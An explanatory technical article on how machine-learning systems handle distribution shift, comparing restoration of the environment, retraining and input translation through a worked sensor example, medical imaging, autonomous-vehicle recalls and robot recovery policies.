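# How learned systems respond to distribution shift: restoring the environment, retraining the model, or translating its inputs

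## What changes when the environment shifts, and where a response can act

A machine-learning model is a function that engineers fit to examples. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the trained model then uses them to turn each new input, such as a photograph or a blood count, into an output, such as a name or a diagnosis. The usual methods assume that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. When these distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, a model that did well in testing can do badly.

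There are three ways to respond. Restoration changes the environment, the sensor or the system's own situation so that inputs again come from the training distribution. Retraining changes the model's parameters to suit the new conditions. Translation freezes the model's parameters and passes each new input through a map that makes it resemble the training data. The training conditions are called the source, and the changed conditions are called the target.

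### The chain from environment to output

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. For a single model, the chain is shorter. A sensor turns the state of the environment into an input, and the model turns that input into an output.

A shift can enter at any link. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include a camera that has begun to blur, a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, fog thicker than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. The model's output can also change the environment. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes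 with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, applicants change their shoes, and the pattern breaks without anyone having become more creditworthy.

Restoration acts before the sensor produces the model's input, as when someone cleans the lens or the robot drives back to a road like those in its training data. Translation changes the input between the sensor and the model, and retraining changes the model itself. Restoration can therefore let the sensor collect new information, while translation and retraining can use only what the sensor delivered.

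Researchers often divide these responses differently. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time learning as any update during use to a "writable state", which may be the input or the parameters. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) groups adapting the model and adapting the sample under one heading, as separate categories. Neither scheme has a natural place for physically restoring the environment.

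### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the input and y is the right answer, or label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing. It can be factored as p(x)p(y | x), the probability of an input times the probability of each answer given that input, or as p(y)p(x | y), the probability of an answer times the probability of each input given that answer. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

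In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training set contained no cartoons. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, argues that such a change makes no difference to a model that has p(y | x) right everywhere. The shift hurts performance in regions where the training data were sparse and the model had to extrapolate.

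In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Wong (2022) uses the waves of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example in the lecture notes *Distribution shift*. The signs of infection stay much the same, but the share of people infected rises and falls. A given cough is more likely to mean infection at the peak of a wave than in a trough, so p(y | x) also changes, and Bayes' rule determines exactly how.

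Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. The type of shift depends on the task. Wong classifies "soda" and "pop" as covariate shift because in that task the word is part of the input rather than the label.

Usage is loose in other ways too. Covariate shift is also called "population drift", and label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift", according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026). Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which the definition above does not cover. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* also reports a more substantial criticism, that the pure types are too narrow for many ordinary tasks, where inputs and class frequencies change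 together. The paper studies a broader type that results from a covariate shift and a label shift in succession.

A broken sensor fits none of the three neatly. Storkey calls this case domain shift. An unobserved quantity x₀ determines the answer, and the sensor reports x = f(x₀). Domain shift occurs when f changes but p(y | x₀) does not. Hodge and colleagues classify blurred cameras and the Celsius mix-up as covariate shift, which is right only if each reported value still calls for the same answer as before. That isn't true of a thermometer that switches units, because a reading of 30 now means a different temperature.

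### What each response must achieve

Let subscripts S and T mark source and target, and let f now stand for the model trained on the source.

Restoration must bring back the original joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, so that p(x, y) = p_S(x, y) after the intervention. Bringing back the old inputs is not enough if their correct answers have changed. If restoration succeeds, the model's accuracy returns to its old value, whatever the model is, and the person doing the repair does not need to understand the model.

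Retraining must find the parameters θ that minimise the error on the target distribution, P_T(f_θ(x) ≠ y). This error does not depend on the source distribution, and its minimum may be higher or lower than the model's error before the shift. Computing the target error requires target labels. Without them, a method has to minimise a substitute calculated from the inputs alone.

Translation requires a map g such that the old model, applied to g(x), gives the right target answer, f(g(x)) = y, as often as possible. This requirement alone is too easy to satisfy, because a map could meet it by solving the target task itself and then giving the model a stock photograph of the correct class. Translation is worth having when g is simpler than a new model or can be found without target labels. Without labels, the usual guide is that g(x) should be distributed like source inputs. A perfect translation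 of the old data must meet this condition, but meeting it is not sufficient, because a map can match the input distribution and still swap the classes.

### A faulty sensor

Suppose a machine sorts parts into two equally common classes, negative and positive, from one reading per part. Readings of negative parts follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, written N(−1, 1), and readings of positive parts follow N(+1, 1). The model labels a part positive if its reading is above 0 and negative if it is below. Each class mean is one standard deviation from this cutoff, so the model is right 84.1% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable because the two distributions overlap, and no other rule does better.

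Now a fault adds 1.5 to every reading. The negative class moves to N(0.5, 1) and the positive class to N(2.5, 1), while the cut stays at 0. The model still classifies 99.4% of positive parts correctly but only 30.9% of negative ones, and its accuracy falls to 65.1%. The class frequencies are unchanged, but the probability that a part with a given reading is positive has changed. For a reading of 0.75, it falls from 82% to 18%.

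All three responses work perfectly here:

- A technician repairs the sensor, and the readings return to N(−1, 1) and N(+1, 1).
- An engineer retrains the model, which moves the cut from 0 to 1.5, midway between the new means.
- An engineer leaves the model alone and subtracts 1.5 from each reading before the model receives it.

Each brings accuracy back to 84.1%. Moving the cut to 1.5 and subtracting the offset of 1.5 from the input produce the same classifications, since x > 1.5 exactly when x − 1.5 > 0. In a model this small, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

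The equality assumes that the engineer knows the offset or has enough data to find it. In many dimensions, estimating it from limited data can noticeably raise the error. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse two normal classes like these and derive an approximate error for a classifier that estimates the class means from labelled samples. With the same class separation as here, 100 dimensions and 100 samples per class, their formula gives an error of about 21%, against 15.9% for a classifier that knows the means. Estimation error alone can therefore keep a model retrained on a small target sample from regaining its old accuracy.

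### Lost information

If the faulty sensor also saturates and cannot report anything above 0.5, it reports 0.5 for every part whose true reading is −1 or more.

| Response | Fault adds 1.5 | Fault adds 1.5 and saturates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Cut at 1.5, or subtract 1.5 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Best possible cut or map | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| Repair | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The frozen model does no worse than before, because its cut at 0 lies below the ceiling of 0.5 on readings. The second fault therefore can't be detected from the model's accuracy. But the old correction is now harmful. Its cut at 1.5 is above every possible reading, so it puts every part in the negative class, and the machine is right half the time.

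The figure of 73.9% comes from counting the parts that the ceiling merges at 0.5. Half of the negative parts have true readings below −1 and still arrive as distinct values. The other half arrive as 0.5, as do 97.7% of the positive parts. The best rule is therefore to call 0.5 positive and anything lower negative, which is right for 50% of the negative parts and 97.7% of the positive parts. A retrained model can adopt this rule directly. A translator can get the same result by mapping 0.5 to +1 and subtracting 1.5 from everything else. Neither can do better, because any function must treat all parts that arrive as 0.5 alike.

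Turgeman and Tirer prove the general statement. If the answer y determines the distribution of x, and z depends on y only through x, then the best classifier working from z makes at least as many errors as the best classifier working from x. In the example, x is the true reading and z the saturated one. A translated reading g(z) and the output of a retrained model are both computed from z, so the bound applies to them too. Repairing the sensor avoids the bound by removing the step from x to z, but this only helps with parts that pass the sensor afterwards, and readings already on file stay merged.

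The theorem limits the best possible classifier, not a frozen one, which is why subtracting 1.5 from an unsaturated reading could help so much. The subtraction let a poorly fitting model use information already in the reading, without adding any. Turgeman and Tirer remark that processing inputs to bring them closer to the training data should help an already trained classifier.

Whether a distortion loses anything depends on which values it merges. A one-to-one map such as adding 1.5 is safe because it can be reversed, as *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) shows. The paper's example of an unsafe map is the absolute value, which here would give the two classes identical distributions and leave every method at 50% accuracy. But a map can also merge values without reducing accuracy. If the sensor had saturated at 2 instead of 0.5, all the merged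 readings would have been on the positive side of the best cut, and accuracy would still have been 84.1%.

Control engineers use their own version of translation, which has a similar condition. In "fault hiding", which *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018) applies to power equipment, a block between the faulty plant and an unchanged controller makes the plant's behaviour resemble that of a healthy one. *Fault Tolerant Control of Power Systems in presence of Sensor Failure* (2015) uses a "virtual sensor" that reconstructs the missing measurement from the remaining ones and a running estimate of the system's state. The method requires the faulty subsystem to remain observable, meaning that its outputs over time still determine its internal state. A virtual sensor can recover more than a correction to a single reading could, because it uses other measurements and a model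 of the dynamics.

Cameras are a close real-world counterpart to the saturated sensor, since an over-exposed photograph has permanently lost its bright detail. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) tested ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on an existing collection of photographs of images on a screen, taken under varied lighting and camera settings. The model scores 80.4% on the original images, but it scored 39.2% on photographs taken with the camera's automatic exposure. Tent, a method that updates part of the model during use without labels, lowered this to 32.0%. Leaving the model frozen, trying 27 camera settings and keeping the shot on which the model was most confident gave 73.8%. On a harder set, which they photographed themselves and which shows objects that do not emit light, the model scored 13.1% with automatic exposure, 16.0% with Tent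 and 34.6% with the chosen camera settings. The comparison was uneven, because Tent had only the automatic exposures to work with, while the camera controller could choose among 27 other pictures of the same scene. But acting at the sensor is what makes that choice possible, and a deployed camera would have it too.

### When only the labels change

Suppose the sensor is healthy but the factory swaps its two labels, so that every part it used to call positive is now negative, and vice versa. The readings stay the same, but the model's accuracy drops from 84.1% to 15.9%.

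No test on the inputs can reveal this. Such tests, including the standard statistical ones that compare two batches of data, compute a number from a sample of readings and raise an alarm if the number is large. The distribution of that number depends only on p(x), which has not changed, so the test raises alarms at its ordinary false-alarm rate. Watching the model's confidence does not help either, because confidence is also a function of the input. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same argument with cats and dogs.

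The swap is an extreme case of a general limit. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on the target only if the source data, the target inputs and one's assumptions about the shift together determine p_T(y | x). The paper illustrates this with two overlapping normal curves whose proportions change. In the sorting machine, suppose the readings now look like a mixture of 20% from the lower curve and 80% from the upper. If positive parts have become more common (label shift), the best cut moves down to about −0.69 and accuracy rises from 84.1% to 88.8%. If the probability that a part is positive, given its reading, has not changed (covariate shift), the cut should stay at 0, and moving it to −0.69 lowers accuracy to 80.1%. The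 inputs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them does not show which shift occurred. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes another such case, in which source and target differ only in how the target is labelled.

Target labels settle the question, and very few are needed for a complete swap. A model that is right 15.9% of the time gets five or more out of ten labelled parts right in only about 1% of trials. Retraining is the general cure, although reversing the sign of each reading would also repair the frozen model in this toy case, because the two classes mirror each other. Real classes seldom do, so a translator for swapped cats and dogs would have to redraw every cat as a dog. If the task changes from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones, the translator would have to recognise the colour, which is the new model's whole task, and then paint the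 appropriate species. *Dive into Deep Learning*, which raises this case, says there is little hope of doing much better than collecting new labels and training from scratch. MIT's *Dataset shift*, a lecture on medical data, similarly suggests transforming the features when the measurement has changed, and retraining on recent data when p(y | x) has changed because, for instance, doctors have a new treatment.

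### Abstaining, and preparing in advance

A system can limit the harm from a shift without correcting for it by abstaining. In Hodge and colleagues' account, detecting an out-of-distribution input, one that the training data hardly cover, triggers human intervention or a safe fallback. If the saturated sorting machine set aside every part with a reading of exactly 0.5 and called the rest negative, it would judge only 26% of all parts but be right on 95.6% of those.

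Engineers may also train the model beforehand to tolerate the shift, which is called domain generalization. A model trained equally on healthy readings and on readings with 1.5 added would place its cut at 0.75 and score 77.9% under either condition, whereas the original model scores 65.1% with the fault and 84.1% without it. Xiao and Snoek note that this kind of training uses no information about the target, so performance degrades when the target lies far from anything in the training data.

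## Operators restoring the conditions the model was trained for

After a shift that nobody prepared for, operators can often find what changed and change it back. The fix may be in the software that delivers the model's data, the sensor, the procedure for collecting data, or the choice of where to use the system.

### Repairing the data pipeline

A deployed model usually gets its inputs from a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects records, computes the quantities the model needs (its features) and delivers them. When one program fails, the model may receive blanks or last week's values, even though nothing in the outside world has changed. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) divides the repair into detecting a drop in performance, diagnosing which component caused it, and fixing the problem. Drops are hard to detect because the correct answers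 needed to measure accuracy often arrive late or not at all.

Teams can't measure accuracy until labels arrive, so they watch substitutes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on seven sessions with practitioners. In five, participants described tracking the model's inputs at prediction time, including the number of missing values, the largest and smallest values, and how far the distribution had moved. In six, they described tracking the predictions as a catch-all. One participant had traced a problem to a feature that was arriving empty from an upstream source. The repair in such a case is to restore the feed, which should return both the count of missing values and the model's accuracy to their usual levels, though the team can confirm the accuracy only once labels arrive.

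Retraining before the repair can hide the fault. Many pipelines retrain models periodically on the latest data and accept the new version if it does well on examples held out from training. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) points out that the held-out examples are probably corrupted in the same way as the training data. The new model then passes its test but may do much worse in use than its predecessors.

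Faults in the systems around a model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of answers from its Claude language models in August and early September 2025. One bug misrouted requests and, by Anthropic's count, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from August 5 to September 4 and another from August 26 to September 5. The remedy was also similar, because engineers fixed the infrastructure instead of training a new model. However, the users' questions had not changed, so this was not a distribution shift in the strict sense.

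Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month, which delayed the repair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

### Control charts and assignable causes

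Walter Shewhart developed statistical process control in the 1920s to distinguish faults from normal variation in the production of telephone equipment. While a process is running well, engineers take samples of a fixed size and measure how much the sample averages vary. They then set control limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the long-run average. They act only when a sample average falls outside these limits, which suggests an assignable cause, meaning a specific change such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material. They look for the cause, remove it, and check later samples to see whether the process has stabilized.

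For example, the sorting machine's healthy readings average 0 over all parts and have a variance of 2. The spread within each class contributes 1 to this variance, and the distance between the classes contributes the other 1. The average of 50 readings therefore has a standard deviation of √(2/50) = 0.2, and the control limits are −0.6 and +0.6.

| Condition | Average reading | Chance that a sample falls outside the limits | Accuracy of the unchanged model |
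|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0.3% | 84.1% |
| Sensor drifts by 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.7% | 83.1% |
| Fault adds 1.5 | 1.5 | over 99.9% | 65.1% |
| Fault adds 1.5 and saturates at 0.5 | 0.3 | under 0.1% | 65.1% |
| Positive parts rise to 80% | 0.6 | 50% | 84.1% |

The chart detects the plain fault almost immediately. It needs about 15 samples on average to detect the small drift, which lowers accuracy by only one percentage point in the meantime. It does not detect the saturated sensor unless the engineers also chart the standard deviation within each sample, which falls from 1.41 to 0.46.

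In the last row, the alarm correctly detects a shift, but the sensor is working properly and the model is as accurate as before. MIT's lecture likewise notes that a shift in medical data does not always hurt performance. If a technician blamed the sensor and subtracted 0.6 from every reading, accuracy would fall to 71.3%, so the method requires finding the cause before making a correction. Here the technician could pass 50 reference parts, whose average reading is on file, through the sensor again. If their average has not changed, the shift comes from the parts on the line rather than the sensor.

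Correcting the sensor when the chart shows no shift also does harm. If the technician re-zeroed it after every sample by subtracting the latest average, each correction would add one sample's chance variation to the next, and the standard deviation of the averages would rise from 0.2 to 0.28.

### Recalibrating the sensor

Sensor calibration uses the same idea as the reference parts. Hospital physicists check a CT scanner by scanning a phantom, an object of known composition. Water should read 0 on the scanner's scale and air −1,000. If the readings are off, a technician adjusts the scanner and scans the phantom again. The adjustment may just add a constant, as a translator might. But the technician gets the constant from an object whose true value is known, whereas a translator without labels has to infer it from patient data, and the patients may have changed as well as the scanner.

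A car cannot stop to photograph a test card whenever the sun is low, so it has to detect a degraded camera from the images themselves. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined how well this works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect glare, airborne dust or similar conditions, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update to its detection of degraded cameras might have affected three of the nine incidents. Tesla also said that a new way of reading the sensor, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation from glare, but NHTSA did not know which cars had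 it. NHTSA has since escalated the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

### Standardising how data are collected

Even well-calibrated instruments can produce different data. Two hospitals may use scanners from different makers, or the same scanner with different doses or image processing. A scanning protocol fixes these settings so that images from a new site resemble those in the training set. The hospitals can check this by comparing phantom scans between sites, and then the model's error rates on patients with known diagnoses.

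*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined one breast screening algorithm on images from three types of machine. The algorithm gives each mammogram a score and flags those above a threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine, instead of a shared one, cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third and improved screening performance. The algorithm still performed worse than the existing system, in which two radiologists read each image and a conference settles doubtful cases.

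A distribution shift can go unnoticed until a system runs on current cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy cases, against 95.2% for the reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the distribution had shifted.

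Neither result measures the benefit of a common protocol. In both cases the remedy was to move the threshold, which is the smallest possible form of retraining and far cheaper than replacing the machines at a dozen hospitals. But moving the threshold changes only how many cases the system flags, not the order in which the model ranks patients. If one scanner's images blur the signs of cancer, the hospital needs better images or a different model.

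### Limiting use to known conditions

Operators who cannot change the conditions can still choose which ones the system operates in. For automated vehicles, regulators call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It specifies where the vehicle may drive itself, on what kinds of road, at what speeds, and in what weather and light.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to name its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must first test for 50,000 miles on public roads throughout the domain, and another 25,000 when it applies to change the domain. It must also submit records of collisions and braking events, and explain what the car does if it is outside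 the domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) says that its driverless taxis are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" in that case, which usually means a safe stop.

An operating domain keeps cars out of difficult conditions only if its description excludes them. Waymo's covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. In 2026 its cars had problems with floods and roadworks, neither of which the description excludes. On April 20 an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed its operations the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The restriction covered 3,791 vehicles and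 was an interim measure while engineers worked on a permanent one.

The roadworks were harder to deal with. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

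The return did not last. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), Waymo issued an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California barred the company from its freeways starting November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that the company was still working on a remedy.

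These counts do not show whether the June software helped, because they don't include the number of freeway miles driven before and after it. They show, however, that a restriction is easy to impose but hard to lift safely. Keeping cars off freeways is certain to prevent freeway incidents, but only returning them to freeways can fully test the remedy. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that California's ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

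### What restoration costs

The most obvious drawback of a restriction is lost coverage. California's order applied to one state, but Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market that had them. A system that stays within familiar conditions also collects no data on unfamiliar ones, so its operator has less data for retraining it.

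Operators often do not control what caused the shift. American hospitals moved from one international system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, and a hospital with a model trained on the old codes could not reverse that change. It also could not simply convert the new codes back, because the mapping between the two systems is not one-to-one, according to MIT's lecture. The lecture suggests mapping both to a common vocabulary, which is a form of translation.

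In other cases the operator could undo the change but should not. Better diagnosis, another item on MIT's list, changes which patients get the label "diabetes". A hospital should not diagnose people less well, or keep a blurrier scanner, only to suit an old model.

Upkeep also has to be repeated. Lenses get dirty again, and California requires makers of automated vehicles to have a process for continually updating their maps as roads change. Monitoring takes continuing work too. If a team charts 100 features every hour with limits at three standard deviations, it will get six or seven false alarms a day, and somebody has to investigate them.

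### Whether restoration only postpones adaptation

Waymo's experience gives some support to the view that restoration only buys time. Keeping the cars off freeways did not improve how they handle cones, and they need better software before they can return. If a change is permanent and the operator wants to work under the new conditions, the model or its inputs will eventually have to be adapted.

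But this view assumes that an adapted model can do as well as the old one did under the old conditions, which is impossible when a fault destroys information, as the saturated sensor did. If the sorting machine's only feature arrives empty, neither retraining nor translation will get more than half of the parts right, while restoring the feed brings back the old accuracy. Likewise, the image from a camera blinded by glare may contain no trace of the car ahead, in which case the remedy has to be a better view, a second sensor or an alert driver.

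Adapting a model to a fault can also turn a later repair into a new shift. Suppose an engineer responds to the fault that adds 1.5 by retraining the model, which moves its cut to 1.5, and a technician later repairs the sensor. The retrained model now misses most of the positive parts, and its accuracy falls to 65.1%, the same as the old model's accuracy under the original fault.

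## Robots and agents returning themselves to familiar states

A robot can sometimes restore familiar conditions without an operator's help. It may need to do so often, because its own actions can cause distribution shift. If a robot knocks over the cup it was reaching for, its next camera image shows an overturned cup, which may not appear anywhere in its training data.

### How small errors compound

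A policy is a model that takes what a robot observes and outputs its next action. Engineers often train one by behaviour cloning, in which an expert demonstrates the task, typically by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to predict the expert's action from each camera image. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that, unlike in ordinary prediction, the policy influences its own later inputs, so they may not come from the training distribution. Because engineers train mainly on successful demonstrations, the data contain few examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

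If a policy trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the T² factor to the policy's inability to recover after a mistake.

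If a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it will take an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. If a controller returned the robot to familiar states after five wrong steps, the averages would be about 0.5 and 1, and the errors would again grow in proportion to task length.

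Ross and colleagues prove a linear bound, uTε, where T is the number of steps, u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers ε by having the expert label those states and then retraining the policy. A recovery policy instead changes which states the frozen policy encounters, using a controller that moves the robot back towards states in the training data.

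Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as robot movements are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In their proof, the demonstrations are consistent with two possible systems, and the feedback that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time with little or no randomness. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid this exponential growth, as can plain behaviour cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

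Robots can also fail because their policies lack memory of recent events. Many robots carry out several predicted actions before using a new image, which engineers often justify as a way to limit compounding errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a stronger reason in their experiments: human experts rely on memory of what they have just seen and done, but most policies receive only the last one or two images. When policies were given a long enough history, the best performers were those that used new images most frequently. A recovery policy would not fix this kind of failure, because the robot can lack the history it needs even in a familiar state.

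### Moving the arm towards the training data

*Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early recovery policy for robots that work from camera images. The "manifold" is the region of possible states that the training data occupy. An encoder E converts each camera image s into a point z = E(s) in three-dimensional space. The researchers trained it so that when the gripper moves by a displacement a, the point shifts by the same amount, giving E(s′) = E(s) + a, where s′ is the image after the move. Given the object's starting position, a second model estimates the density ρ(z), which is high where the gripper often went in the demonstrations.

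The gradient ∇ρ(z) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Because the gripper and the point z move together, this direction is also a movement the arm can make, so the recovery action is π_R(s) = η∇ρ(z), where η sets the size of the step. The robot carries out a blend of this action and the original policy's action π(s):

π̃(s) = w(z)π(s) + (1 − w(z))π_R(s)

The weight w(z) is the density rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The original policy dominates in familiar positions, and the recovery action dominates in unfamiliar ones.

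Reichlin and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot, the ABB YuMi, which had to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one. They trained the policy on 120 demonstrations. In 20 trials, it completed the task 25% of the time without recovery and 55% with it. When they displaced the gripper at the start, it completed the task 10% of the time without recovery and 70% with it. A policy trained on faulty data, with actions recorded one step out of time with the images, never succeeded without recovery but succeeded in half the trials with it. On a second task, pushing the cylinder, recovery made little difference (25% against 20%).

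A density gradient gives little guidance far from the data. If the training positions followed a normal distribution, the slope would be about 450 times smaller at four standard deviations from the mean than at one, so the robot would move back most slowly when it was furthest away. The encoder is also designed to ignore where the objects are, so moving the arm to a familiar position does not help if a bottle is in an unfamiliar place.

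### Moving the object back

In *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) have the robot move an object back toward positions covered by the demonstrations. They mark several points on the object, estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each point's possible positions, and use the gradients of those estimates to choose which way to move the object. They also rescale the gradient so that the object moves faster when it is further from familiar positions.

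A second policy, trained on the same demonstrations, then converts a desired path for the object into arm movements. It represents everything relative to the object's position, so a grasp learned on one side of the table also works on the other. When the estimated density falls below a threshold, this policy takes full control until the object is back in a familiar region.

The researchers collected demonstrations with the object in one part of the workspace and tested the robot with the object in another. They also recorded 100 recoveries on each of the two simulated tasks, added them to the training data and continued training the original policy.

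| Task | Familiar area | Unfamiliar area | Unfamiliar area, with recovery | Unfamiliar area, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (simulated) | 90% | 10% | 93% | 80% |
| Fit a square part on a peg (simulated) | 87% | 0% | 80% | 76% |
| Place a bottle on a plate (real robot) | 60% | 0% | 70% | not tested |

The retrained policy no longer needed the recovery controller and did at least as well as before in the familiar area. Restoration can therefore produce the data for retraining, which partly answers the objection that a system kept in familiar conditions never learns about unfamiliar ones. But the method needs a model of each object and only works with rigid objects. It also rearranges the surroundings to suit the policy. Engineers programmed it to do this, and a system with its own incentives to control its environment would raise different problems.

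### Retracing the arm's path

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models seldom recover from their own mistakes, even when given more time. Landeg and Tambe (2026, *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*) doubled the time limit for three such models on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with many steps, and success rates rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

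Backtrack, a method published in October 2026, adds a small network called a failure prediction head to a robot arm's frozen policy, increasing the number of parameters by less than 1%. The head uses the policy's internal features to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. To train it, the researchers ran each policy thousands of times on its own and labelled each run a success or a failure, so nobody had to demonstrate a recovery. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the policy try again.

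The controller retraces the arm's actual motion, not the motion the policy commanded. If the table blocked the arm, reversing the commanded motion would move the arm back farther than it had come. The controller also reverses the gripper's commands, so the gripper opens when the arm backs up past the point where it grasped an object.

The table shows the results on LIBERO-Long. The policies had the same doubled time limit with and without Backtrack, and time spent retreating counted towards it.

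| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Gain in percentage points | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.00% | 7.40 | 19.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.72% | 1.60 | 30.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.32% | 7.08 | 48.2% |

The researchers chose each policy's settings using three of the five sets of runs behind these figures. On the other two sets, the gains were 7.20, 0.70 and 7.40 points, so the gain for π0.5 is the least certain.

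The arm returns only roughly to where it was, because it carries out each reversed movement slightly inaccurately. On another simulated benchmark, MetaWorld, Landeg and Tambe compared retracing with having the simulator put the arm back instantly, which no real robot can do. The instant return raised SmolVLA's success by 5.72 points, compared with 2.80 for retracing. Inaccuracy does not explain the whole difference, since the instant return also saved time.

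The objects are a bigger problem, because Backtrack does not put them back and the retreating arm may push them further out of place. If failures were purely random and the return restored everything, a single retry would turn 61% of SmolVLA's failures on LIBERO-Long into successes and raise its success rate by about 24 percentage points. The actual gain was less than a third of that, even though Backtrack allows up to three retreats.

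### When recovery does more harm than good

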